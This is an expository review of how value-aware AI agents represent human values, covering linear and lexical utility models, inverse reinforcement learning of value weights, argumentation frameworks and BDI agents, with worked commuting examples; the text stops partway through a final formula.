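# Human moral reasoning and the utility models of value-aware AI agents

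## Values, utility functions and the assumption in dispute

A value-aware agent is an AI system that holds an explicit representation of human values and uses it to choose actions. In most designs the representation is a formula. The designer lists the values that matter in some domain (speed and low fuel use for a route planner, for example), measures how well each option serves each value, and combines the measurements into one score. The agent takes the option with the highest score. If it acts on behalf of a particular person, the score has to represent that person's values.

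The formula might predict most of people's choices even if they do not weigh their values in anything like this way. Records of what people choose can show how well the formula predicts, but finding out whether people weigh their values this way requires evidence about how they reached their choices.

### Values and value systems

In psychology, a value is a broad standard that a person considers important across situations, such as fairness, achievement or care for nature. Norms and attitudes are narrower and usually concern a particular action, object or situation. A person's values and their relative importance form a *value system*. Two people who both value tradition and independence can still disagree because they rank them differently.

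Agent researchers usually start from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in *Understanding values* arranges ten basic values in a circle. Values with similar motives are next to each other, and conflicting values are on opposite sides. The two main oppositions are between self-enhancement (power, achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism), and between openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity, tradition). For example, someone who takes a better job and sees less of their ageing parents puts achievement ahead of benevolence. Hedonism belongs partly to self-enhancement and partly to openness to change. Schwartz, Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues later divided the circle into 19 narrower values.

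Both sides of the dispute over utility models can cite Schwartz. In his theory, people's values form an ordered system of priorities, and the trade-off among competing values guides what they do, much like a weighted score. But Schwartz also writes that the impact of values on everyday decisions is "rarely conscious", and that values enter awareness when an action has conflicting implications for things the person cherishes. People also pursue opposed values through different acts at different times, so a single choice may reveal little about their priorities.

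Values this broad do not determine what to do. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory because it is good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community, so both argue from the same value. Agent designers therefore need a further step, which they call *grounding*, in which they specify how far each option in a given domain serves each value.

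### Utility functions

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a function *u* represents a person's preferences if *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the person finds B at least as preferable as A. So far, the numbers show only the order of preference. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday, the scores 2, 1 and 0 represent those preferences as well as 100, 1 and 0 do.

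Decision theorists use gambles to measure how far apart options are on a person's utility scale. Suppose this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Utilities that represent these distances as well as order are *cardinal*. An agent that adds scores together needs something like this, because adding rankings gives a meaningless result.

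The commonest way of adding is the *linear utility model*, which multiplies each feature or value by a fixed weight and sums the results:

$$u(x) = w_1 v_1(x) + w_2 v_2(x) + \dots + w_m v_m(x)$$

Here $v_i(x)$ is how well option *x* serves value *i*, and $w_i$ is the weight of that value. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a driver choosing between two routes. The driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. All the scores are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

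| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2(−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| By highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2(−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

The highway wins because its large gain on the value less important to the driver outweighs its small loss on the more important one. Under a *lexical ordering*, where lower-ranked values only break ties between options that are equal on higher-ranked ones, the city route would win.

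The weights also depend on the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn. If fuel is measured in units ten times as large, the sustainability scores shrink to −0.20 and −0.12, and the city route scores higher under the same weights, at −3.80 against −4.32. So "efficiency matters twice as much" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the unit for each value.

Real drivers do not make the same choice every day. A *random utility model* allows for this by keeping the scores fixed and making the choices noisy, so that the better option is only chosen more often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe such models as maximization over randomly perturbed utilities. For a choice between two options, a standard formula is the Bradley-Terry or logistic one:

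$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(u(B) - u(A))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The highway leads by 0.2, so the driver takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 55 per cent. Multiplying both weights by ten increases the lead to 2 and the probability to about 88 per cent. The weights (2, 1) and (20, 10) would describe the same driver if choices had no noise, but with noise, a driver with the larger weights takes the higher-scoring route more consistently. Alignment researchers often write this scale factor separately, as a "rationality parameter" that runs from zero (random choice) to infinity (always the best option).

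This kind of noise covers random slips, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from the formula systematically, for instance when rewording the same options changes their choice. A model that leaves out the weather also could not distinguish the waverer from a driver who takes the highway whenever it rains, in a place where it rains on 55 days in 100. Behavior that the model treats as noise may therefore follow a rule that its designer never thought of.

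### The as-if reading and the process reading

The *as-if reading* of a utility model is the claim that people choose as though they maximized the function, whatever goes on in their minds. The *process reading* is the claim that their minds carry out the weighing the function describes, consciously or not. *Value-based deliberation* means deciding by consciously considering how the options serve or harm one's values. This is a narrower idea, so someone could accept the process reading and still think such deliberation is rare.

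Economists have mostly defended standard utility theory on the as-if reading, and their usual comparison is with an expert billiard player. The equations of motion predict the player's shots rather well, but that doesn't imply that the player is solving equations.

Three drivers in the route example might all take the highway for different reasons. Ana weighs time against fuel at two to one. Ben took the highway on his first day in the job and has not thought about it since. Carla follows her father's rule of keeping out of the city centre. The linear model fits all three, and a longer record of the same trip would not distinguish them. If they all got electric cars and the two routes then scored equally on sustainability, Ana should switch to the city route, which leads by 0.6 on weighted efficiency alone, while Ben and Carla would stay on the highway. The decision process can therefore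 matter even to a designer who cares only about prediction, because a model that gets the process wrong may fail as soon as circumstances differ from those in the data.

Philosophers have made the point more generally. Elliott's undated draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses Zynda's observation about expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a person's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility, they also fit the maximization of some other quantity, combined with degrees of belief that do not obey the rules of probability. This leaves open whether the two descriptions are competing accounts of the person's psychology or the same account in different notation. The *Utility function* entry in Arbital, an online reference work, states more simply that behaviour can be consistent with more than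 one utility function, and that the agent may not represent any of them explicitly.

A formula that looks more psychological does not settle the matter either, because a better fit to observed choices is still only evidence about choices. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, complain that behavioural economists set out to make economics more realistic but fell back on as-if arguments, adding parameters to improve that fit.

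The inference also fails in the other direction. If nobody in an interview study reported weighing anything, that would be evidence against value-based deliberation and, to some extent, against the process reading. The as-if reading would remain tenable as long as its predictions were accurate.

### Predictive loss and process mismatch

*Predictive loss* is the share of human choices that a model gets wrong. Because people do not always answer the same question the same way, no model can predict every choice, so it is often fairer to count only the predictable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a perfect model could get 90 choices in 100 right and a utility model gets 81. The utility model's predictive loss is 19 per cent of all choices but only 10 per cent of the predictable ones.

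*Process mismatch* is a difference between the steps a model takes and the steps the person takes, even when they reach the same choices. The model of Ben shares none of his steps, but it loses no predictive accuracy until the electric car arrives.

How much each of them matters depends on the agent's job. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers on recommender systems treat the task as showing users the items they are most likely to engage with. For that task, predictive loss is almost all that matters, and it makes little difference how a viewer came to like detective films. The same papers also assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. That assumption goes beyond prediction, because people click on many things they would not defend on reflection.

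An agent that justifies a medical decision must do more than recommend the right treatment. Tzeng and Dignum treat healthcare as a clear case for building in values, because different values may lead people to choose different treatments. They also want explanations to include the values considered and the reasoning behind the trade-off. Suppose an agent recommends surgery to a patient and explains that she values length of life above comfort. If she actually leans towards surgery because her sister had it and did well, the agent may have made the right recommendation with a false justification. Her doctor might then rely on that justification in a later decision, perhaps about chemotherapy, where it supports the wrong choice. Tzeng and Dignum similarly warn that an explanation can credit a decision to the wrong value when values depend on one another.

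### What the dispute is about

Tzeng and Dignum's general objection is that a utility function applies values directly to each decision. They argue that values often influence behaviour only indirectly, by shaping routines, norms and the possibilities for action that people find around them. Conflicting and interdependent values are also hard to capture in a utility function, because the designer has to allow for all kinds of exceptions and combinations.

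They offer two examples about getting to work. In the first, a person who cares about the environment drives in during a storm and makes up for it by giving up a weekend car trip to a museum. This person looks inconsistent if each trip is scored separately, but acts consistently with the value over a longer period. In the second, a parent takes the children to school by bike and cycles on to work, which looks best for the environment. But the parent arrives late for a meeting and loses some of the motivation to support an environmental policy at work that would have done far more good than the environmental harm of one car ride.

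These illustrations come from a position paper that reports no experiments, and they don't all count against the same thing. The storm example is an objection to scoring single trips. A function defined over whole months could account for it, but would be much harder to learn from behaviour. The bike example seems to be mostly about foresight, since a function that included the company policy would have favoured the car if anyone could have predicted the effect. Only the claim about routines and norms threatens the process reading, and settling it requires evidence about people. Even if that claim is true, the as-if reading could still hold, because a routine that grew out of someone's values may produce much the same choices as weighing those values afresh.

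The case for utility models rests largely on what engineers can do with them. Tzeng and Dignum grant that a utility function lets a system model trade-offs and find the best option by the measure its designer has defined. Written rules, the main explicit alternative, require designers to rank competing values in advance and keep adding conditions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize the utility approach, concede that utility functions are useful in practice because they are compact. A list of comparisons between options would take far more space and give little guidance in a new situation.

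People can also check a weight. A driver who sees that the agent counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability can object. The designer can change the number and see which routes change, and a researcher can compare the predicted choices with the real ones and count the errors. The claim that people draw on their values in complicated ways is probably closer to the truth, but nobody can run it on a computer or show that it is wrong.

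Wider alignment research often assumes utility maximization by default. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on utility maximization, explicitly or implicitly. The high share relying on utility maximization was to be expected, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, a method with utility maximization built in. The 79 per cent figure is uncertain, since the annotators agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defined values.

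Researchers who build value-aware agents tend to be more explicit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adopt the as-if reading. They write that their model need not match how humans reason when they make moral judgements, and hypothesise that it can "represent the human value-based deliberation outcomes with a sufficient precision". The hypothesis does not specify how much precision is sufficient, and the answer would presumably differ between a route planner and an adviser on surgery. In a footnote, they leave testing in real-world scenarios to future work. Their own experiments use simulated agents that already choose by weighted value scores, so the formula could not have failed there as it might with people.

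## How value-aware agents turn values into decisions

An agent with a ranking of someone's values still needs a rule for deciding what to do for them when those values favour different options. Researchers have built agents on several such rules. Each relies on an assumption about the person, for instance that they would give up any amount of one value for enough of another.

### One ranking, three decisions

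For example, a commuter might rank the environment first, punctuality second and safety third. The table shows how three ways of getting to work score on each value, from 0 to 1. The last column is the weighted sum of these scores, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Option | Environment | Punctuality | Safety | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
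| Bus | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

A linear utility model narrowly chooses the bus. A lexical ordering chooses the bicycle. Under that rule, option *x* beats option *y* if it scores higher on the first value in the ranking on which the two differ:

$$x \succ y \iff v_k(x) > v_k(y) \text{ for some } k, \text{ and } v_i(x) = v_i(y) \text{ for all } i < k$$

The bicycle and the bus already differ on the environment, so it makes no difference how late the cyclist arrives.

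Now suppose the commuter will lose their job if they keep turning up late, so they rule out any option that scores below 0.6 on punctuality. That leaves only the car, so the commuter drives to work every day even though they still care most about the environment.

Some of this disagreement comes only from the choice of weights. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 keep the same ranking of values but favor the bicycle, which scores 0.70 against 0.65 for the bus, so a linear model can match the lexical choice here. When scores vary continuously, however, there may be no utility function that represents a lexical ordering. No weights that keep this ranking will lead a linear model to choose the car. Compared with the bus, the car gains 0.4 on punctuality and 0.1 on safety but loses 0.6 on the environment, and the loss outweighs the gains as long as the environment has the largest weight. An agent that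 used a linear model and saw this commuter drive every day would have to conclude that punctuality or safety matters more to them than the environment. It might then recommend the car for a Saturday outing, even though nobody is waiting for them to arrive.

Decisions under a lexical ordering also depend on how finely the designer measures. If the designer rounds the environment scores to whole numbers, the bicycle and the bus tie at 1, punctuality breaks the tie, and the commuter takes the bus. With very fine measurement, exact ties almost never happen, so the values below the first rarely affect the decision.

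### Scoring states of the world

The most direct design defines each value as a measurement of the world and evaluates an action or rule by whether it improves that measurement. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that designers express a value as a goal suited to the context. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and career advancement for equal work, while at home it might mean an even division of chores. A goal can be met to different degrees. For equality of wealth, the agent could use the Gini index, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same wealth to 1 when one person has everything.

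The agent can then evaluate *norms*, which are rules that govern behaviour. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) describes a world by its possible states, the actions available in it and the transitions they cause. Adding a norm changes the transitions. The norm is aligned with a value to the extent that the new transitions lead to states preferable under that value. Suppose a simulated community ends up with a Gini index of 0.40 without any tax, 0.35 under a flat tax and 0.30 under a progressive one. Both taxes are aligned with equality, the progressive tax more strongly. Montes and colleagues suggest that agents could work out such effects by formal reasoning or simulation, and then negotiate over which norms to adopt.

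An agent's assessment of a decision can depend on when it measures the effects. *Measuring Value Alignment* calculates over paths through the world, whereas an earlier method by Montes and others, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe it, looks at the final outcomes that norms permit. A road closure that causes a year of chaos and then cleaner air could score well on final outcomes but badly over the whole path.

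This design assumes that people care about rules because of their effects. Montes and colleagues state that a norm "is not moral in itself". This assumption fits poorly with someone who thinks it is wrong to jump a queue even when nobody loses by it. The designer could add "number of queues jumped" to the description of the world and score it, but the score would only encode a rule the person already held, without explaining why they hold it.

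Montes and colleagues represent a goal's importance with a satisfaction threshold instead of a weight in a sum. An agent that cares deeply about equality is satisfied only when the Gini index is low, while one that cares little tolerates a high index before it acts. A threshold describes a person who wants *enough* equality, whereas a weighted sum describes one who always wants more and will give up a fixed amount of other goals for each further step. The two people would behave alike in a very unequal community but differently in a fairly equal one. Montes and colleagues do not implement an agent, and they leave open how designers should find out people's goals and thresholds.

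### Learning the measures and the weights

Designers who specify all of this by hand will get some of it wrong, so a second line of work tries to learn it from people. The main method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent learns to maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

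Many reward functions usually fit the same choices. If someone always picks *a* when *b* and *c* are also available, any function that ranks *a* highest fits, including some that rank *b* and *c* in the wrong order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues address this problem by splitting the task in two.

Value-aware agents first learn a reward function for each value from comparisons. An expert judges how much better one of two trips serves a value such as sustainability, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means equally well. The logistic formula converts the difference between two trips' scores into such a judgement, so here it gives a degree of difference rather than the probability of a choice. For the highway and the city route, sustainability scores of −1.2 and −2.0 correspond to a judgement of 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the expert's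 judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the trips, a perfect fit recovers their true scores up to a shared constant, which doesn't affect how the trips compare.

The second step finds one person's weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights, computes how often an agent with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares the results with the person's behaviour. If the person uses main roads more often than the simulated agent does, the algorithm shifts the weights towards the values that main roads promote, then repeats the comparison.

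The method needs strong assumptions about the person:

- The value of a whole trip is the sum of the values of its parts. This makes it hard to represent someone who offsets one car trip by giving up another, unless the description of each situation includes a record of earlier trips.
- The person combines values linearly, with no negative weights.
- An agent that puts values first can reproduce the person's decisions. Needs, personal goals and other motives only count when two options tie on values.
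- People in the same society mean roughly the same thing by each value. The dispute over the polluting factory already violates this.

The third assumption looks the hardest to defend for real drivers, who get hungry and have friends to visit. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and suggest that their model might eventually be one module in a broader model of human behaviour.

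The method was tested on simulated agents in two settings. In one, firefighters choose among five actions in 400 possible situations, guided by professionalism and a value called proximity, which means saving lives whatever the consequences. The algorithm recovered the weight the firefighters gave each value to within about 0.002, and the learned model correctly ranked more than 99 per cent of random pairs of action sequences.

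The other setting is a road network of 714 segments, adapted from a map of Shanghai, and its results are more informative about the as-if and process readings. One simulated driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The algorithm estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. These weights are clearly wrong, yet they reproduced the driver's choice of routes exactly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so drivers who care about fuel and drivers who care about time take much the same trips. The model still ranked 95 per cent of random pairs of routes correctly, though many of those routes were ones no sensible driver would take.

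The learned weights predicted the driver's actual routes with zero loss, but an explanation based on them would wrongly attribute a concern for sustainability to the driver. This happened even though the algorithm had access to the simulated drivers' exact decision policies. A real application would have to estimate behaviour from a limited number of trips.

### From individuals to societies

Learning separate weights for each person takes a lot of data. Some researchers therefore sort people into groups and learn one set of weights per group. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) does this with real travel choices by about 388 people, using time, cost and comfort as the values. With at most three groups allowed, the averages over ten runs were:

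| Group | Members | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Preferences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 80% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 82% |

The model gets between 13 and 20 per cent of people's preferences wrong, depending on the group. That seems respectable for three sets of weights shared among several hundred people, and giving each person their own weights might reduce the error. But these are everyday trade-offs between features that a transport planner would measure anyway, and the model may not do as well on choices between, say, loyalty and fairness.

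It is also unclear whether the weights reflect people's general values or the circumstances of their trips. In the group that cares most about time, 23 per cent reported business travel, more than twice the average share. Someone visiting a client at their employer's expense has good reason to put time ahead of cost, but may well do the opposite on holiday. A model with one fixed set of weights per person would represent the business traveller's priorities on that trip as their general values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues see a similar problem in their own work and propose weights that change with context, so that a driver could favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas.

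*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping method to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm alternates between assigning each simulated person to the group whose weights fit them best and updating the weights and the shared meanings of the values. At the same time, it learns how to act for each group and continues to collect people's comparisons of new action sequences it has tried.

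An earlier version of the algorithm learned only from a fixed set of comparisons. In the firefighter setting it reproduced about 92 per cent of the preferences held back for testing, but an agent trained on its reward functions behaved incompetently. The version that kept making new queries reached 97 per cent, and an agent trained on its reward functions behaved nearly as well as one trained on the true rewards. A model can apparently accurately rank examples that people have already judged and still be of little use for choosing actions, because the agent searches for high scores among sequences that nobody has judged.

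### Limits and separate objectives

Designers can also use a value to restrict what an agent may do. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum will break a promise if the other benefits are large enough, but an agent constrained to keep its promises will not consider breaking one. Constraints suit people who describe some of their values as limits, as the commuter in danger of losing their job does with punctuality.

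*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) treats the weight of every value as a minimum standard. The agent accepts a possible fact about the world only if it meets the standard for every relevant value. Someone who puts a high weight on taste will send bad coffee back, while someone who puts a low weight on it will drink any coffee and won't favour the better cup. In a linear model, even a small positive weight on taste would make that second person choose the better cup, other things being equal.

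If the commuter's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 serve as minimum standards, only the bus meets all of them. If the standard for punctuality rises to 0.6, no option meets all three, because the car fails the environmental standard and the other two options are too slow. People would presumably then relax one standard, and the model needs a further rule to predict which. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is strict and leave softer versions to other work.

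Rewards can act like constraints on reinforcement learning agents. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues built an agent that pursues its own goal while respecting given norms and a ranked set of values. According to Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, it represents both the norms and the values through reward functions. Their example is a car that tries to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy ground (comfort). In any design of this kind, a penalty works as a limit only if it exceeds anything the agent could gain by incurring it. If the car earned 1 point for each minute saved and lost 10 for endangering a pedestrian, it would endanger a pedestrian to save 11 minutes.

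A more cautious approach keeps the values as separate objectives for as long as possible. The agent first discards any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one value and no better on the rest. The remaining options are *Pareto-efficient*. This step requires no weights, and almost everyone could accept it, but it often rules out few options, and in the example it rules out none of the three commutes.

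Most systems then use weights again to choose among the remaining options, which means they can't represent some reasonable people's choices. Imagine a worse bus service that scores 0.5 on the environment, 0.5 on punctuality and 0.6 on safety. It is Pareto-efficient, since the bicycle is less punctual and the car is dirtier. But the average of the bicycle and the car is 0.55, 0.55 and 0.65, which is better on every value. Whatever the weights, the bus therefore scores below that average, and so below at least one of the other two. A commuter who wants to avoid a very low score on any value would always choose this bus, and no weighted sum could represent that choice. The problem can't arise in the tests by Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, because they created their simulated people from weighted sums.

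### Arguments that promote values

In *value-based argumentation*, the agent considers arguments for and against an option, each of which appeals to a value. The approach builds on the work of Phan Minh Dung, who represented a debate as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon observes that people often accept that an opposing argument has force without being persuaded by it. For example, one person wants to raise income tax because it promotes equality, and another opposes this because they think enterprise should be rewarded. Each may accept that the other has a point and still think their own value matters more.

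Bench-Capon therefore distinguishes an attack from a defeat. An attack defeats an argument unless the person ranks the value that argument promotes above the attacker's value. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds. Given a ranking, the agent accepts all undefeated arguments, removes the arguments they defeat, and repeats the procedure with those that remain.

Sometimes a person should accept an argument no matter how they rank the values. Bench-Capon calls such an argument *objectively acceptable*. Suppose that argument P attacks Q, Q attacks R, and R attacks P, where P and Q appeal to equality and R to enterprise. If enterprise ranks higher, Q's attack on R fails, so R stands. If equality ranks higher, R's attack on P fails, so P stands and defeats Q, R's only attacker, and R stands again. An agent could therefore rely on R without knowing anything about the person's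 priorities. Under the weighted models, it could choose without that knowledge only if one option were best on every value.

The method gives yet another answer for the commute. Suppose the arguments for the bicycle and the bus both appeal to the environment, the argument for the car appeals to punctuality, and each argument attacks the other two. If the environment ranks higher, the argument for the car loses. The arguments for the bicycle and the bus defeat each other because they appeal to the same value, so the method can't choose between them. Bench-Capon regards this as a dilemma with no rational grounds for choosing. A weighted model could choose because it takes into account that the bicycle is cleaner.

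The basic framework thus assumes that people rank their values but do not measure how far each option serves them. *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, by Morgan and Wyner, describes a related model by Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon that records only whether a step from one state to another promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. In one example, a farmer has to get a chicken, a dog and some seeds across a river, and decides what to take on each crossing by asking which values the move promotes or demotes. Many people can probably answer such questions more easily than they can rate a bus's sustainability from 0 to 1. However, the model cannot distinguish a small benefit to a value from a large one.

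A single ranking may also be too rigid. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) presents Bench-Capon's rule alongside a newer framework by Sadowski and Chudziak, which specifies which attacks succeed in each context. A designer could then let the argument for the car prevail on the morning of a meeting and fail on a Saturday. But if any attack may succeed in one context and fail in another, the model can fit almost any behaviour and is less informative about what the person values.

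### Beliefs, desires, intentions and valuings

A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent resembles everyday explanations of behaviour more closely than the other designs do. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent takes to be true about the world, possibly wrongly; desires as representing its goals, preferences and values; and intentions as the goals it has decided to pursue. In most such systems, the designer writes plans in advance as fixed sequences of actions, and the agent selects one that suits its goal and the situation.

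Some researchers add *valuings*, which help the agent choose when several plans would work. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) uses them to explain an agent's behaviour. In its main example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, an office or a shop. If it goes to the shop, it might explain that it could not get office coffee because Ann was not in her office. That explanation needs only a goal and a belief. When more than one source is available, the explanation can include a valuing, which in this paper is a statement that one option is preferable to another.

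A statement of preference may not mention any value. "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee" could reflect thrift, taste or a dislike of queues. Morgan and Wyner found that researchers use "valuing" sometimes for a preference among values and sometimes for preferences more generally, and they warn that this causes confusion. The difference matters for value-aware agents, because an agent can use a preference for thrift over taste to choose tea as well as coffee, which it can't do with a stored preference between two kinds of coffee.

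Stored plans make habit easier to represent in this design. A BDI model could give Ben, the driver who takes the highway out of habit, the goal of getting to work and a single plan for getting there, without any valuing. He would then take the highway even in an electric car, but the designer would first have to find out that habit explains his trips.

### How common the designs are

Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles, published since 2000, on agents that reason with values. They classified the articles by how they represent values, so their categories only partly match the designs above. Going by the articles they list, 36 treat values as named objects or states, 12 use functions that return a score, and 4 use plain numbers, with a few articles in more than one group. Another 4 have no explicit representation of values, and their designers built the desired behaviour directly into the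 system. One of these describes a program that allocates school places in a way meant to promote equality but does not represent equality itself.

By this count, a minority of the articles use utility-style scoring. Articles that treat values as named objects often rank them, and some give them numerical weights. In 16 of the 57 articles, values are discussed in dialogues between parties. Bench-Capon's argumentation frameworks are the most prominent example.

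These proportions depend heavily on how Morgan and Wyner searched. In the digital libraries, they searched only for articles that mention "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation", which favours argumentation, and they excluded systems that learn values from data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who survey value-awareness from the learning side, report that existing proposals use consequentialism "by far" the most, usually in a form that treats each value as a separate source of good. Newer kinds of agent also use weighted sums. In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to decide what a household agent should do next, but the objective is still a weighted sum over seven values adapted from Schwartz.

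Some designers have tried to make the values interact. Morgan and Wyner mention two systems that use all ten of Schwartz's values and adjust the influence of each according to whether related values support or oppose it. In a plain weighted sum, by contrast, benevolence contributes the same amount whether or not power is also at stake.

The most common problem that Morgan and Wyner found was complexity. Comparing every possible consequence under several values can take too long for an agent that has to act in real time. In argumentation, finding out whether *some* ranking of the values would make an argument acceptable can be computationally intractable, even in quite restricted cases. This suggests another reason to doubt the process reading of these models, since a person on the way to work has even less time for such calculations than a computer does. The second most common problem was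 generality. Researchers often illustrate a framework with a small invented example and leave its wider use to future work, partly because they lack realistic scenarios and data. Morgan and Wyner recommend building shared dilemmas and datasets for comparing different methods.

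## What a utility function can and cannot represent

No weighted sum can represent the commuter who always avoids a very low score, but a different utility function can. If the designer multiplies the three scores instead of adding them, the worse bus service gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, well above the bicycle at 0.080 and the car at 0.081. So an objection to the linear model may not apply to other utility functions, though some objections apply to any rule that gives each option one number.

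### When a utility function exists

Preferences must meet two conditions before any utility function can represent them. They must be *complete*, meaning that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be *transitive*, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Both conditions are necessary because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would need utilities with *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A), which is impossible.

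With finitely many options, these two conditions are enough. The designer sorts the options from worst to best and numbers them in that order, giving tied options the same number. *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of course notes by Dean, extends this to infinite lists. The designer takes the options one at a time and gives each new one a number between those of the worse and better options already numbered. Such a number always exists because there is a fraction between any two fractions.

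Options that vary continuously don't fit on any list, even an infinite one. A third condition, *continuity*, then guarantees a utility function. If one series of options approaches *x*, another approaches *y*, and the person finds each member of the first at least as good as its counterpart in the second, continuity requires that they also find *x* at least as good as *y*. Preferences therefore can't reverse at the limit. Dean proves a version of this theorem, which is due to the economist Gérard Debreu. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. A commuter who cares only about arriving by nine has a preference that changes abruptly at that time, but a function that assigns 1 to being on time and 0 to being late still represents it.

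### When values can be added

Adding values together requires *independence*, which means that how a person trades some values against each other must not depend on how the options do on the remaining values. Suppose a patient cares about length of life, comfort and mobility. A gentle care plan scores 0.8 on comfort and 0.3 on mobility, and a demanding one scores 0.4 and 0.7. If she would live one year under either plan, she prefers the gentle one. If she would live twenty years under either, she prefers the demanding one, because she would put up with the discomfort in order to walk. A sum of separate scores can't represent both preferences, because length of life adds the same amount to each plan's total and so can't change which plan scores higher.

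A function that multiplies mobility by the remaining decades of life, and then adds comfort, can represent her preferences. It scores the gentle plan higher in the first case, 0.83 to 0.47, and the demanding plan higher in the second, 1.8 to 1.4. Tzeng and Dignum's objection that values depend on one another applies mostly to functions that only add values together, and a designer who knows about the dependence can include it.

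Debreu also proved that if at least three values matter and preferences are continuous, independence for every group of values guarantees that some sum of separate scores represents the person's preferences. With only two values, the theorem needs an extra condition. The designer may still have to rescale each score before adding. For example, the commuter who avoids low scores ranks options by multiplying scores, which gives the same order as adding their logarithms. This person's preferences therefore satisfy independence but don't fit the linear model. No rescaling would make a sum represent the patient's preferences.

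*On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) uses a weaker condition, under which a gain on one value is always an improvement if the others stay fixed. The patient meets this condition, as does anyone with a lexical ordering, so it can't be enough to justify adding the values together.

### Lexical orderings

Lexical orderings are complete and transitive but can violate continuity, because the smallest loss on the first value outweighs any gain on the second. Suppose someone ranks honesty above kindness, both measured on continuous scales, and suppose a utility function *u* represents this ordering. Dean's proof that no such function exists takes four steps:

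1. For any level of honesty *a*, compare two options with that much honesty and kindness of 1 and 2. Kindness breaks the tie, so *u*(*a*, 2) > *u*(*a*, 1). Each level of honesty therefore has its own interval of utilities, from *u*(*a*, 1) to *u*(*a*, 2).
2. If *b* is a higher level of honesty than *a*, then *u*(*b*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 2), so the intervals never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and non-overlapping intervals contain different fractions.
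4. There would then be a different fraction for every real number *a*. But it is possible to list all the fractions and impossible to list all the real numbers, so *u* cannot exist.

If the scores come in steps, a sum with steep enough weights works. Suppose the designer scores the three commutes in tenths, so that each value runs from 0 to 10. The function

$$u = 121 \times \text{environment} + 11 \times \text{punctuality} + \text{safety}$$

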